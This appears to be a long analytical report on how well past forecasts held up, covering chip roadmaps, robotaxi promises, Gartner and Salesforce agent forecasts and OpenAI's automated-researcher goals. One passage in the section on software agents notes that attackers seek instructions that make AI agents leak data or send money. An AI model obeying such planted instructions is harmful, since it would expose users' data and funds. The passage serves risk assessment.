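Coordination helped with transistor counts because companies could solve the problems by spending more on them, but it could not lower the voltage at which transistors leak. Chipmakers responded by putting several processors on each chip and later adding specialised ones. Gargini says this brought performance growth back near its historical rate. A forecast of total computing performance would have been much more accurate than a forecast of clock speed.

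The industry eventually made the opposite error. The 2015 edition suggested that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021, MIT Technology Review reported. In 2023 Gargini expected them to shrink for at least another decade.

### Promises of driverless cars

Self-driving companies had no shared roadmap. Each announced its own dates, usually without a list of the problems it still had to solve.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
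|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | A mass-produced car without a steering wheel or pedals, in a ride service by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars by 2021 | People drove almost all Lyft rides in 2021 |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Not done by January 2026 |
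| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in 2022; GM stopped funding its taxis in December 2024 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 new cars, enough for a million trips a day, by about 2022 | At least 3,600 cars in September 2026, and probably under 100,000 trips a day |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | About 32 in Austin in January 2026 |

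The table is a selection, so it doesn't give a base rate. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, which includes the Lyft promise and several of Tesla's, lists only misses. Companies did keep some dates. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, said it would open a commercial service in Phoenix in 2018 and did so that December, though with trained drivers still behind the wheel.

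Tesla made the most promises, and Longterm Wiki's *Elon Musk* lists those of its chief executive with their dates. In December 2015 Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years. In February 2018 he said a coast-to-coast drive was at most six months away, and in December 2020 he was "100% confident" that a car would be able to drive itself anywhere the next year. Adding a fixed delay doesn't correct these forecasts, because the promised date moved back as time passed. Musk made such a promise almost every year whatever the state of the technology, so another one should hardly have changed anyone's estimate.

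The promises also had few consequences for Musk. In 2024 a judge dismissed a shareholder lawsuit over them, ruling that they were "corporate puffery". A month later Musk admitted that his predictions had been too optimistic, and promised unsupervised driving in Texas and California in 2025. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, but with an employee in each car to monitor it.

GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before giving up, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion when Argo AI closed. Researchers at the Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion of investment in self-driving technology between 2014 and 2017. The investors were right that driverless taxis would work, but most were wrong about when, and many backed the wrong company.

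Market forecasts from the period are harder to score. By 2016 Business Insider's research service was predicting 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Its definition included cars that steer and brake while a driver watches. Carmakers were selling millions of those a year by 2020, so the forecast was probably right or even too low. But a reader who took "self-driving" to mean that nobody had to watch would have overestimated the number by a factor of many thousands. Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer made a clearer prediction, which turned out to be wrong. He said in 2016 that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025.

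### Driverless service in late 2026

Waymo now runs a large robotaxi business. In early September 2026 it carried the public in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened to everyone in three of them, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo 2026, *From the road*). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

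The best figures come from California, where companies must report to a regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from these filings that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates totalling at least 3,600 cars, about 2,100 of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If cars elsewhere are as busy as those in California, the national total is about 600,000 rides a week. Herger raises the possibility of 4 million a month, or more than 900,000 a week. To reach that total, each car outside California would need to give about 55 rides a day, more than twice the Californian rate, unless those fleets are much larger than Bloomberg's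 minimum figures.

These cars still depend on people. Waymo's remote staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times per hundred rides and once every 206 miles. No one approves each turn, so the deployment is autonomous, but it needs a staffed control room. Nearly half of the miles had no passenger. Hubbard points out that remote help rises with miles driven rather than with rides, so the empty miles cost money too.

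### Why unattended driving took so long

A car that makes a serious mistake every thousand miles can still be a good product if a driver is watching, because the driver catches the mistake or, in most cases, takes the blame for missing it. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $240 million over a fatal crash in which its Autopilot system had been steering, but it assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver. Without a driver, the company running the car has to prevent these mistakes itself and can't share the blame. Tesla sold millions of cars with driver assistance while it struggled to run a few dozen taxis, so wide use of driver assistance was poor evidence that driverless cars were close.

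The remaining mistakes involve rare situations. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, but very few test miles would have included a person trapped under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the accident. GM stopped funding the taxis the following year.

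Rare failures also take a great deal of driving to find or rule out. If fatal accidents happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the probability of seeing none in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. American traffic kills about one person for every 80 million miles driven, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer. Waymo's test cars drove 630,000 miles in California in 2020, and at that rate they would have needed about 380 years to cover the distance. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter of 2026, which would reduce the time to less than two years.

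A company can collect the strongest evidence of safety only after it starts operating at scale. Each tenfold improvement also takes about ten times as many miles to demonstrate. Simulation reduces the road testing needed, but mainly for situations that engineers have thought of. Regulators and companies therefore expand service in steps. In August 2026 California approved Waymo's expansion to a total of 18 counties, and the company said it would enter them gradually. Service can also shrink, as it did when Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026. Hubbard finds that Waymo's Californian rides fell to about 288,000 a week during July and August.

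### Whether technical measures predicted better

California also requires companies that test with a driver on board to report disengagements, which are when the driver takes over because the system has failed or because safety requires it. These reports appeared every year while the companies were making their promises, so an assessor could have compared the promises with the reports.

In its first report, Google counted 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles, or one every 1,240 miles. Its project became Waymo, which reported one every 11,000 miles for 2018 and one every 30,000 for 2020. Progress was fast and fairly steady, but at the 2020 rate, a taxi that drives 50,000 miles in a year would still need one or two interventions.

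The reports were most useful for checking whether a launch was close. For 2018, Cruise reported one disengagement every 5,200 miles, or about ten a year for the same taxi. Anyone who read this in February 2019 had good reason to doubt GM's plan to launch at scale that year, and GM postponed the launch in July. Tesla reported almost no autonomous test miles in California in most years after 2016. This suggested that the company wasn't collecting the evidence it would need for a driverless permit there, though it didn't show how good its software was.

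The measure was nearly worthless for choosing between companies. Cruise reported one disengagement every 28,500 miles for 2020, almost the same as Waymo, but the two companies later fared very differently. In 2021 Waymo's figure worsened to one every 8,000 miles, probably because it moved more testing to crowded San Francisco streets, but its business kept growing. Companies chose where to drive and had some discretion over which takeovers to report, so the number could rise or fall without any change in the software. The measure was a better guide than the dates companies announced, but only to whether unattended driving was still some way off.

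### How far the comparison carries over to software agents

Software spreads much faster than cars. Waymo has to buy each vehicle and get each state's permission, whereas Anthropic changed the default for a large group of Claude Code users in a day. The time Waymo took to grow from its first driverless rides to its present size is therefore a poor estimate of how long a reliable software agent would take to spread. Testing is also faster, because a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once.

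Many software errors can also be undone. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, and a shop can reverse a mistaken refund. Whether it makes sense to stop checking an agent's work depends roughly on this condition:

probability of an error × cost of the error < cost of checking

Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking an action costs $2 and fixing an error costs $50. A firm then saves money by not checking once the agent fails less than 4% of the time. If an error could instead delete a customer database and cost $1 million, the agent must fail less than once in 500,000 actions before skipping the checks saves money. By the same reasoning as for fatal accidents, the firm would need about 1.5 million actions without a failure to be confident of that rate. The same agent could therefore reasonably run unattended on the first task for years before anyone trusted it to do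 the second unattended.

The decision to let an agent work unattended depends on the losses its mistakes would cause whoever makes that decision. A developer who accepts no liability may recommend unattended use long before a careful customer would agree to it, and a customer who ignores harm to other people may also allow it too early. A developer who has to pay for mistakes has a reason to wait, as robotaxi companies did.

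Test results can also be more misleading for AI agents than for self-driving cars. Few people try to make a taxi crash, but attackers do search for instructions that will make an agent leak data or send money. If an attacker learns how to cause a failure that occurs once in a million ordinary actions, it may happen on every attempt. Copies of an agent share the same flaws, so an attacker who finds a weakness at one firm can use it against many others the same day.

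Some of these differences suggest a shorter delay for AI agents and others a longer one, so an assessor cannot simply add the delay in self-driving cars to an AI company's dates. That delay is probably far too long for low-stakes, reversible work. The history of self-driving cars is a better guide for actions such as large payments or changes to live databases, where an assessor should expect a long period in which agents can do the work but people still have to approve it.

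## Analyst and vendor forecasts for business agents

Most published forecasts about business agents come from analyst firms or software vendors. They usually give a number and a year, but few are easy to check because the forecasters rarely define what they are counting.

### Three forecasts from Gartner

In a June press release, Gartner (2025) forecast that by 2028 agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously, up from 0% in 2024, and 33% of enterprise software applications will include agentic AI, up from less than 1%. But it also forecast that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls.

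The forecast of cancellations can come true alongside the other two, as an invented company shows. The company uses 100 applications, and the suppliers of 33 of them add an agent in a routine update. It also starts ten agent projects of its own and cancels five. One of the surviving projects is an agent that decides which department should receive each incoming email. If the company's staff and software together make 10,000 decisions a day, and 1,500 are about where to send an email, this one agent makes 15% of the decisions, even if the agents in the 33 applications are all switched off.

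None of the decisions in this example's 15% are consequential. Gartner's figure counts sending an email to the wrong department and paying a fraudulent invoice as one decision each, so someone assessing risk would learn little from it even if it proved exactly right.

In *Agentic AI im Unternehmen*, the consultant Januschewsky (2026) discusses three figures of 40% that worry small businesses in German-speaking countries. Two are Gartner's figures for the share of applications with agents and the share of projects cancelled. The third is McKinsey's figure for the share of large companies that are scaling agents up. Januschewsky sees no contradiction between them and asks what each such study counted: applications with an agent feature, firms with a pilot, or firms with an agent in live operation.

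### Whether anyone could score them

Gartner's forecast about decisions can't be resolved as worded. There is no agreed unit for counting decisions, so approving an expense claim might count as one decision or as one for every receipt. A company can count its agents' actions from its logs, but it doesn't log everything its employees decide, so it can't calculate the share. The 0% starting value also depends on a definition, because spam filters and fraud checks were blocking emails and payments without anyone's approval long before 2024. A scorer would have to replace the forecast with something narrower, such as the share of customer complaints that software closes without an employee, and decide whether "by 2028" means the start or end of that year.

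The forecast about applications is easier to score. A scorer could draw a random sample from a software catalogue and test each product for an agent, but would have to decide how to weight the products. If every product counts equally, thousands of obscure programs outweigh the few that most office workers use. Weighting by number of users means a few large vendors could raise the total by many percentage points with one update. Either rule would work if the scorer chose it beforehand, but Gartner didn't specify one in the release.

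A survey could measure cancellations, but the result would depend on which projects it included. Suppose companies have 100 agent projects under way in mid-2025 and cancel 60 of them by the end of 2027. They start another 200 during 2027 and have time to cancel only ten of those by the end of the year. The cancellation rate is 60% for the projects that existed when Gartner made its forecast, but 23% for all 300. Some companies would also struggle to say how many projects they had cancelled. In a later Gartner survey, roughly 11% of organisations didn't know what their own function had spent on AI in 2025.

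Even if 40% of agent projects are cancelled, as Gartner forecast, the figure would be hard to interpret, because Gartner gave no cancellation rate for other experimental software projects. If those are cancelled about as often, the forecast is no evidence that agents work badly. However, Anushree Verma, the Gartner analyst behind the forecast, argued in June 2025 that the models of the time were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals autonomously. Models have improved a great deal since then, which removes one reason to cancel projects but does less to fix unclear value or poor risk controls.

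A forecast's denominator can also change when other people repeat it. Le Fil IA's *Les entreprises qui réussissent avec les agents IA limitent leur autonomie* (2026), a French summary of an American article, dates Gartner's forecast to mid-2026 and applies it to projects "currently in production". Gartner made the forecast a year earlier, about projects it described as mostly early experiments. Abandoning 40% of agents in production would be a much more serious failure than abandoning experiments, which companies often do.

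### The data underneath

Gartner published little of the evidence behind these percentages. The June release cites a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% said it had invested conservatively, 8% said it had not invested, and 31% were waiting or unsure. The random error for a sample this size is under two percentage points, but people who attend a technology analyst's webinar are probably more interested in new technology than the average manager. The poll asked about investment, and those answers alone aren't enough to estimate how many projects will fail.

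A more useful survey is one that Gartner (2025) ran in May and June of the same year. It asked 360 people in charge of business applications, all at organisations with at least 250 employees. Three quarters were piloting, deploying or had already deployed some form of AI agent. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying *fully* autonomous agents, which Gartner defined as those that need no human oversight. Since the 15% includes organisations that were only thinking about it, the share actually running such an agent must have been lower. (This 15% has nothing to do with the 15% of decisions forecast for 2028, though the two are easy to confuse.)

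The respondents' other answers explain some of their caution. Only 19% had high or complete trust in their vendor's protection against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and 74% thought that agents gave attackers a new way in. 13% strongly agreed that they had the right structures to govern agents. The answers are now eighteen months old, and the share running fully autonomous agents may have grown since. But the survey covered human oversight directly, so it is better evidence about autonomous deployment than any of the three forecasts.

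Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of agentic AI vendors were real. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, that is at most about 6.5%. The release doesn't name the 130 or describe the test Gartner used, so buyers can't check whether a vendor is among them, and other analysts can't repeat the count.

### More applications with agents, but not more autonomy

Several things have to happen between a vendor adding an agent to an application and that agent acting without approval. If work is spread evenly across applications, then roughly:

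share of work done without approval = applications with an agent × agents switched on × work given to the agent × actions nobody approves

Each term is a share of the one before it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of applications have an agent, customers switch on half of these, the agents do 20% of the work in those applications, and half of that work is done without approval. Agents then do 1% of all work without approval. A year later, 40% of applications have an agent, but the newer customers are more cautious, so the share switched on falls to 30% and the share of agents' work done without approval falls to 25%. The agents still do 20% of the work where they are switched on. The share of all work that agents do without approval, which is what matters for risk, has fallen by 40%, to 0.6%, even though the share of applications with an agent, which is what analysts forecast,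 has doubled.

Vendors can also raise the first term by rebranding assistants, chatbots and older automation tools that lack substantial agentic abilities, a practice Gartner calls "agent washing." In Gartner's usage, an assistant waits for a person's instructions, while an agent can carry out a complex task from start to finish.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, shows how hard it can be to tell renaming from improvement. When Salesforce (2024) launched Agentforce, its range of business agents, one of the products was "Agentforce (formerly Einstein Copilot)". The company said it had upgraded the old assistant so that it could make a plan and act on it, which would justify the new name. In October 2025, however, Salesforce added "Agentforce" to the names of about two dozen products, and less than a year later it removed the word from some of the biggest,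 according to Dina (2026). Sales Cloud, for example, became Agentforce Sales and then Sales Cloud again. A count of agent products by name would have shown a surge and then a decline, even though the agents inside Sales Cloud stayed on offer throughout.

Revenue categories can mislead in the same way. Salesforce (2026) now divides its revenue into two main groups, one of which is "Agentforce Apps". The company sold sales and service applications for many years before it had agents, so much of that group's revenue presumably has little to do with agents.

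### Revisions and expired dates

Two months after the June release, Gartner (2025) forecast that 40% of applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026. That share is higher than the 33% it had forecast for 2028, at least a year sooner, and for what sounds like a narrower category. Gartner quoted the same analyst, Verma, both times but didn't mention the earlier figure, so readers can't tell whether it had revised its forecast or was counting something else.

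The August release also forecast how many enterprise applications would have AI assistants by the end of 2025, a deadline that has now passed. The wording IT-Online reprinted was "almost every" application. Gartner updated the release on 5 September, and its text now has "most", although the summary at the top still has "the vast majority". If 60% of applications had an assistant by the deadline, the forecast was right under "most" but wrong under the other two wordings. Gartner did not name a count that would settle whether the forecast was right.

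Gartner has softened another claim in the release. Hill's *Gartner* (2025), a news story from the day after the release, reports the firm's forecast that agents *will* drive about 30% of enterprise application revenue by 2035. Gartner now presents this as its best case. The correction was sensible, but articles that quoted the stronger version are still online.

In November 2024 the consultancy Deloitte made a forecast with clearer terms, predicting that 25% of companies using generative AI would launch agent pilots or trials in 2025, rising to 50% in 2027. Gartner's finding that 75% of its respondents were piloting or deploying agents by mid-2025 suggests that Deloitte's figure for that year was too low. The comparison is rough, since Gartner surveyed only larger organisations and let them decide what counted as an agent. Still, analyst firms can underestimate how quickly companies will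 try something new, just as some underestimated computer sales and advertising.

Gartner does not appear to have revised its cancellation forecast. An analyst from its Japanese branch was still discussing it in August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). Gartner has also added new forecasts. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Gartner* (2026) reports one that 70% of enterprises will, by 2028, abandon agent systems that a vendor's engineers built while working inside the customer's business. 钛媒体's *Gartner 2027十大技术趋势* reports another, that 25% of corporate security breaches will be traceable to the misuse of AI agents by 2028. The breach forecast is more useful to people who assess risk, and easier to check, because companies investigate breaches and often have to report them.

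### Salesforce's billion agents

When Salesforce launched Agentforce in September 2024, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, set out a "vision" of "one billion agents with Agentforce by the end of 2025". Fortune (2024) reported that a week later he wanted a billion agents with customers "in the next 12 months", which would have brought the deadline forward to September 2025.

Benioff also had a nearer goal that is easier to check, which Fortune (2024) describes as tens of thousands of customers using Agentforce in their operations by January 2025. By the end of that month, Salesforce had closed 5,000 Agentforce deals, just over 3,000 of them paid (Salesforce, 2025). Even if each deal was with a different customer already using the product, 5,000 is a quarter of 20,000, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" can reasonably mean.

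Salesforce's target of a billion agents is harder to assess because the company didn't define an agent. It had closed over 18,500 deals by the end of October 2025, about half of them paid (Salesforce, 2025). Three months later the total was 29,000, according to Salesforce's *RPO Exceeds $72B, Up 14% Y/Y; $15B OCF*. Salesforce didn't give the number of agents in the highlights of either set of results. To reach a billion agents with 29,000 deals, it would have needed an average of more than 34,000 agents per deal. At ten agents per deal, it would have reached 0.03% of its target.

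Agentforce's revenue also suggests that Salesforce did not reach a billion agents in the usual sense of the word. By January 2026, subscriptions were worth $800 million a year, which would be only 80 cents a year for each of a billion agents. At launch, a single conversation was priced at $2. Salesforce could appear to have met the target only if "agent" meant something like one completed task, since it had counted 2.4 billion of those by the same date.

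IDC, another analyst firm, forecast 1.3 billion agents by 2028 in a May 2025 paper that Microsoft sponsored. The forecast uses the same vague unit, and neither number can be checked without a rule for when two copies of a program count as two agents.

Annual subscription revenue from Agentforce still rose from over $500 million in October 2025 to more than $1.5 billion in mid-2026, and Benioff called it the fastest-growing product in the company's history. But that is only about 3% of Salesforce's revenue. Salesforce Ben, a news site for users of its software, puts adoption in autumn 2025 at about 12,000 of 150,000 customers, or 8%. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* described customers as still unsure whether their data and organisations were ready.

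Outsiders will now find it harder to follow Salesforce's AI revenue. The company left the figure out of its December 2026 results after giving it for four quarters, according to *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026). It gave a count of tasks instead. The count was 7.2 billion for the quarter, compared with a restated 4 billion for an earlier period, according to *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (EconoTimes, 2026). It covers AI "features" as well as agents, and Salesforce has already changed how it calculates the number. A task may also be trivial, or an employee may have checked it.

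Salesforce's acquisitions are stronger evidence of what the company believes than Benioff's vision of a billion agents, because the company had to commit money to them. During the quarter, it completed a $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, a customer service start-up, and agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, which automates customer service (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). This suggests that Salesforce expects demand for customer service agents to last, though it may also mean that the company thought its own were falling behind.

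### Start-ups that disappeared

Unlike Fin, which had a product to sell when Salesforce bought it, some earlier start-ups had mainly a plan. Former Google and OpenAI researchers founded Adept in 2022 to build an agent that could use any software as a person does. It gave a demonstration that September and raised more than $400 million. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its team, before the agent was widely available.

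Rabbit announced a $199 pocket device, the R1, in January 2024. The company said a "large action model" would operate apps for the owner. When the first devices arrived that spring, they worked with four services, including Spotify and Uber, and reviewers found them unreliable.

Adept and Rabbit were right that agents would learn to operate ordinary software, as ChatGPT Agent did in 2025, but they were wrong about how soon they could deliver such agents themselves. Someone studying roadmaps today could easily miss that mistake, because a list of current agent companies would leave out Adept.

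The effect on a base rate can be large. Suppose ten start-ups promise a working agent within two years. Two deliver on time, one delivers late, and seven close or are sold without delivering. A researcher who later examines only the three survivors will find that two kept their promise, a success rate of 67%, when the true rate is 20%. To avoid this error, the researcher has to list the companies at the time they made their promises and then find out what happened to each. Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index can't supply such a list for earlier years, because it describes products available by the end of 2025.

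A company can disappear without having failed, as Fin's price shows, so the researcher also needs to know what each company had delivered before it was sold or closed. A surviving company can also stop mentioning its targets. An investor who began following Salesforce in 2026 would find deals and tasks in its results, and might never hear about its target of a billion agents.

### What these forecasts are good for

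Gartner bases its market forecasts on a model of each market, its own research and conversations with clients, and the forecasts normally look five years ahead. Clients use them to test business plans and check their own projections. For example, a manager planning next year's software budget needs to know whether suppliers are about to add agents and charge for them. A firm that talks to thousands of buyers and sellers is well placed to answer that, even if its percentages are rough.

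Market totals need careful reading because definitions of the market vary. *Agentic AI Governance Gaps Risk $206.5B in Spend* (Blake, 2026) reports that Gartner expects spending on agentic AI to rise 139% to $206.5 billion in 2026, which implies about $86 billion in 2025. Yet Gartner's August release put agentic AI at 2% of enterprise application revenue in 2025. Even if that revenue had already reached the roughly $1.5 trillion in Gartner's best case for 2035, 2% of it would have been only $30 billion. The spending total must therefore include a lot besides agents in business applications, and a buyer who used it to estimate the price of such agents would be far off.

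The forecasts are also evidence about what vendors will do, partly because vendors read them. In August 2025 Gartner told software executives that they had three to six months to set a strategy for agents or risk falling behind. An executive who took this advice would probably add an agent to their company's product, which would help make the forecast for applications come true. The forecast for autonomous decisions is much less self-fulfilling, because customers also have to trust the agent enough to stop checking it.

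Analysts' vocabulary also shows what buyers are asking for. Vendors relabel chatbots as agents because they think customers want agents, so widespread relabelling is evidence of demand, though not necessarily of capability. But it matters who is using the words, because vendors can use analysts' comments as publicity. Salesforce's launch announcement, for example, included praise for Agentforce from an IDC analyst under the heading "Analyst's Take".

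For assessing risk, the share of applications with agents is most useful as a measure of how quickly agents' autonomy could change. An agent that asks for approval today may need only a new setting to work without it, as happened with Claude Code in August 2026. If 40% of business applications already contain an agent, a few large vendors could affect many companies within weeks by changing a default, whereas companies that still had to buy and install an agent would take much longer.

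## OpenAI's roadmap from chatbots to an automated researcher

OpenAI builds the systems it forecasts, so it can see unfinished versions and decide how hard to push to meet a date. Its executives have described the order in which they expect new abilities to arrive. They have also given dates for some of these abilities, and several of those dates have passed.

### Five levels and a few dates

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's executives had shown staff a scale with five levels. *Chatbots* hold conversations. *Reasoners* solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools. *Agents* spend several days taking actions for a user. *Innovators* come up with inventions, and *organisations* do the work of an organisation. The executives put OpenAI at the first level and close to the second. The scale had no dates, so only the order of its levels could be tested against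 later events.

In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on a personal blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". In June, Altman wrote that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, systems that could work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and robots that could do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027.

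OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Four agents followed within a year:

| Agent | Launch | What it does | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | Operates websites through its own browser | US subscribers paying $200 a month |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with sources | Subscribers paying $200 a month |
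| Codex | May 2025 | Writes and tests code in a copy of the user's project | Subscribers paying $200 a month, and some business customers |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Combines Operator's browser with deep research | Paying subscribers |

OpenAI correctly predicted that reasoners would come before agents. Its dates were also right, but predicting them took little foresight. Operator came out less than three weeks after Altman's January post, so OpenAI must have nearly finished building it by then. Three of the four agents were already on sale when Altman wrote in June that agents had arrived. They also fell short of the 2024 description of an agent, which involved taking actions for several days, not searching for half an hour.

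Altman's claim about use was the boldest part of the January prediction, and it probably came true after 2025 for most companies. In Gartner's mid-2025 survey, fewer than 15% of organisations were running fully autonomous agents. Programming changed faster. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the share of users who had given Codex at least one task that would take a person over an hour rose to 70.2% between December 2025 and May 2026. This figure counts users rather than tasks, so it includes anyone who tried one long task and gave up. Use is also very uneven. By June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by using many agents at once.

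Altman's January prediction could not be proved wrong, because he wrote only that the first agents "may" join the workforce and did not specify a number of companies.

### New mathematics in 2026

The prediction for 2026 has done much better. In October 2025 Altman thought it plausible that the models of 2026 would begin to make "small discoveries", with medium or larger ones by 2028, which now looks too cautious. By August 2026 OpenAI was announcing results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

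OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others that day and made more corrections later in the month, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Many of the proofs came with a formal version that a computer can check, so mathematicians did not have to trust OpenAI that those were correct.

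Unlike most demonstrations, the release also comes with a count of the problems attempted. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore made progress on roughly 9% of them. An earlier OpenAI account of GPT-5's contributions to science contained only case studies, which the company described as curated illustrations and not a systematic sample.

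A success rate of 9% is excellent for open problems in mathematics, because a correct proof is valuable and a wrong one does little harm once someone catches it. The same rate would make an agent useless for paying invoices. So OpenAI could produce an "innovator" without first making agents reliable enough to act unattended, even though innovators come after agents on its scale. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't imply that autonomous deployment is already routine.

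Altman's prediction about robots is for 2027, but it is vague enough that someone could argue it has already come true, since AI models help direct robots in warehouses and factories.

### A target with a month attached

In a livestream on 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced two goals that are much easier to check. By September 2026 it wanted AI "research interns" that could meaningfully speed up its researchers by using a lot of computing power. Altman added in a post on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. By March 2028 OpenAI wanted a fully automated AI researcher that could complete larger research projects on its own. During the livestream, Altman argued that a dated goal with a definition was more useful than another attempt to define AGI to everyone's satisfaction.

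Both executives said they might fail. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the dates could be quite wrong, and Altman recalled that the company had set goals and "missed them miserably before". Altman called the goals "plausible", but Bellan's TechCrunch story was headlined *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, which made them sound like a promise.

OpenAI named no set of tasks, success rate or outside judge for deciding whether it had succeeded, and its description of the intern changed over the following year. In March 2026 Pachocki described a system that could take over tasks that would occupy a person for "a few days", according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026). By September the company had added that the tasks would be well defined and a human would direct the work.

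The original goal was faster research. The later descriptions are about what the system can do, which doesn't determine how much it speeds up research. An agent that finishes three-day tasks may not speed up research at all if people need three days to check its work, while one that can only do half-hour tasks may speed it up a great deal if it does thousands of them.

The lack of a threshold also makes it hard to say when OpenAI reached the goal. In March 2026, Pachocki said in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* that AI could take a weekend to finish experiments that used to take a week of coding, but that he still wouldn't let it design a complex system. On a generous reading, OpenAI met its intern goal six months early.

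### What OpenAI reported in September 2026

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had met the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including some work that "would take a skilled researcher a few days".

The most quoted figure is that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI adds up the hours that its agents run, including agents started by other agents, and divides by eight. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) converts this to 24.8 hours of running time per human workday, which four agents running in parallel would reach in just over six hours. An agent that spends all night repeating the same mistake adds to the total, and a model that did the same work in half the time would halve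 it. The figure therefore measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. Fortune's report, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), nevertheless described it as more than three days of "research output" for each day that the humans worked.

The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents by mid-August, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. As Willison (2026) pointed out, median spending was almost flat until July and then rose steeply. OpenAI calculated these amounts at the prices it charges customers, so its own costs were presumably lower. It also counted managers and infrastructure staff in the research organisation as researchers.

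How much OpenAI spends on the agents is better evidence of their usefulness than how long they run, because OpenAI could have used the same chips to train models or sold the capacity to customers. Spending is still rising, and by October the median was $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over a working year, partly because researchers had switched to more expensive models. The Information had earlier quoted Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, as expecting the company to spend as much on Codex for its researchers as on hiring them.

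OpenAI also tried to measure whether the agents succeeded. An AI classifier examined the tasks researchers had given to agents, estimated how long each would have taken a person, and judged the result where it could find one. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

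Some of the other evidence is indirect. Researchers were writing code faster, and in August they ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company had also acquired a lot more computing power. Fewer of them were asking for help in one of the main technical support channels, and a support team had stopped holding office hours. The drop in support requests is useful evidence because the channel's users would not have thought of it as a measure of AI progress. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

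### How close the data come to the definition

OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the report gives success rates for tasks that agents finished without human intervention. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

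Part of this improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If these were the only two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 20% of the tasks to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents did not improve. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its own figures.

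The September success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the classifier could judge 80 of 100 tasks, and 40 of those succeeded, the reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

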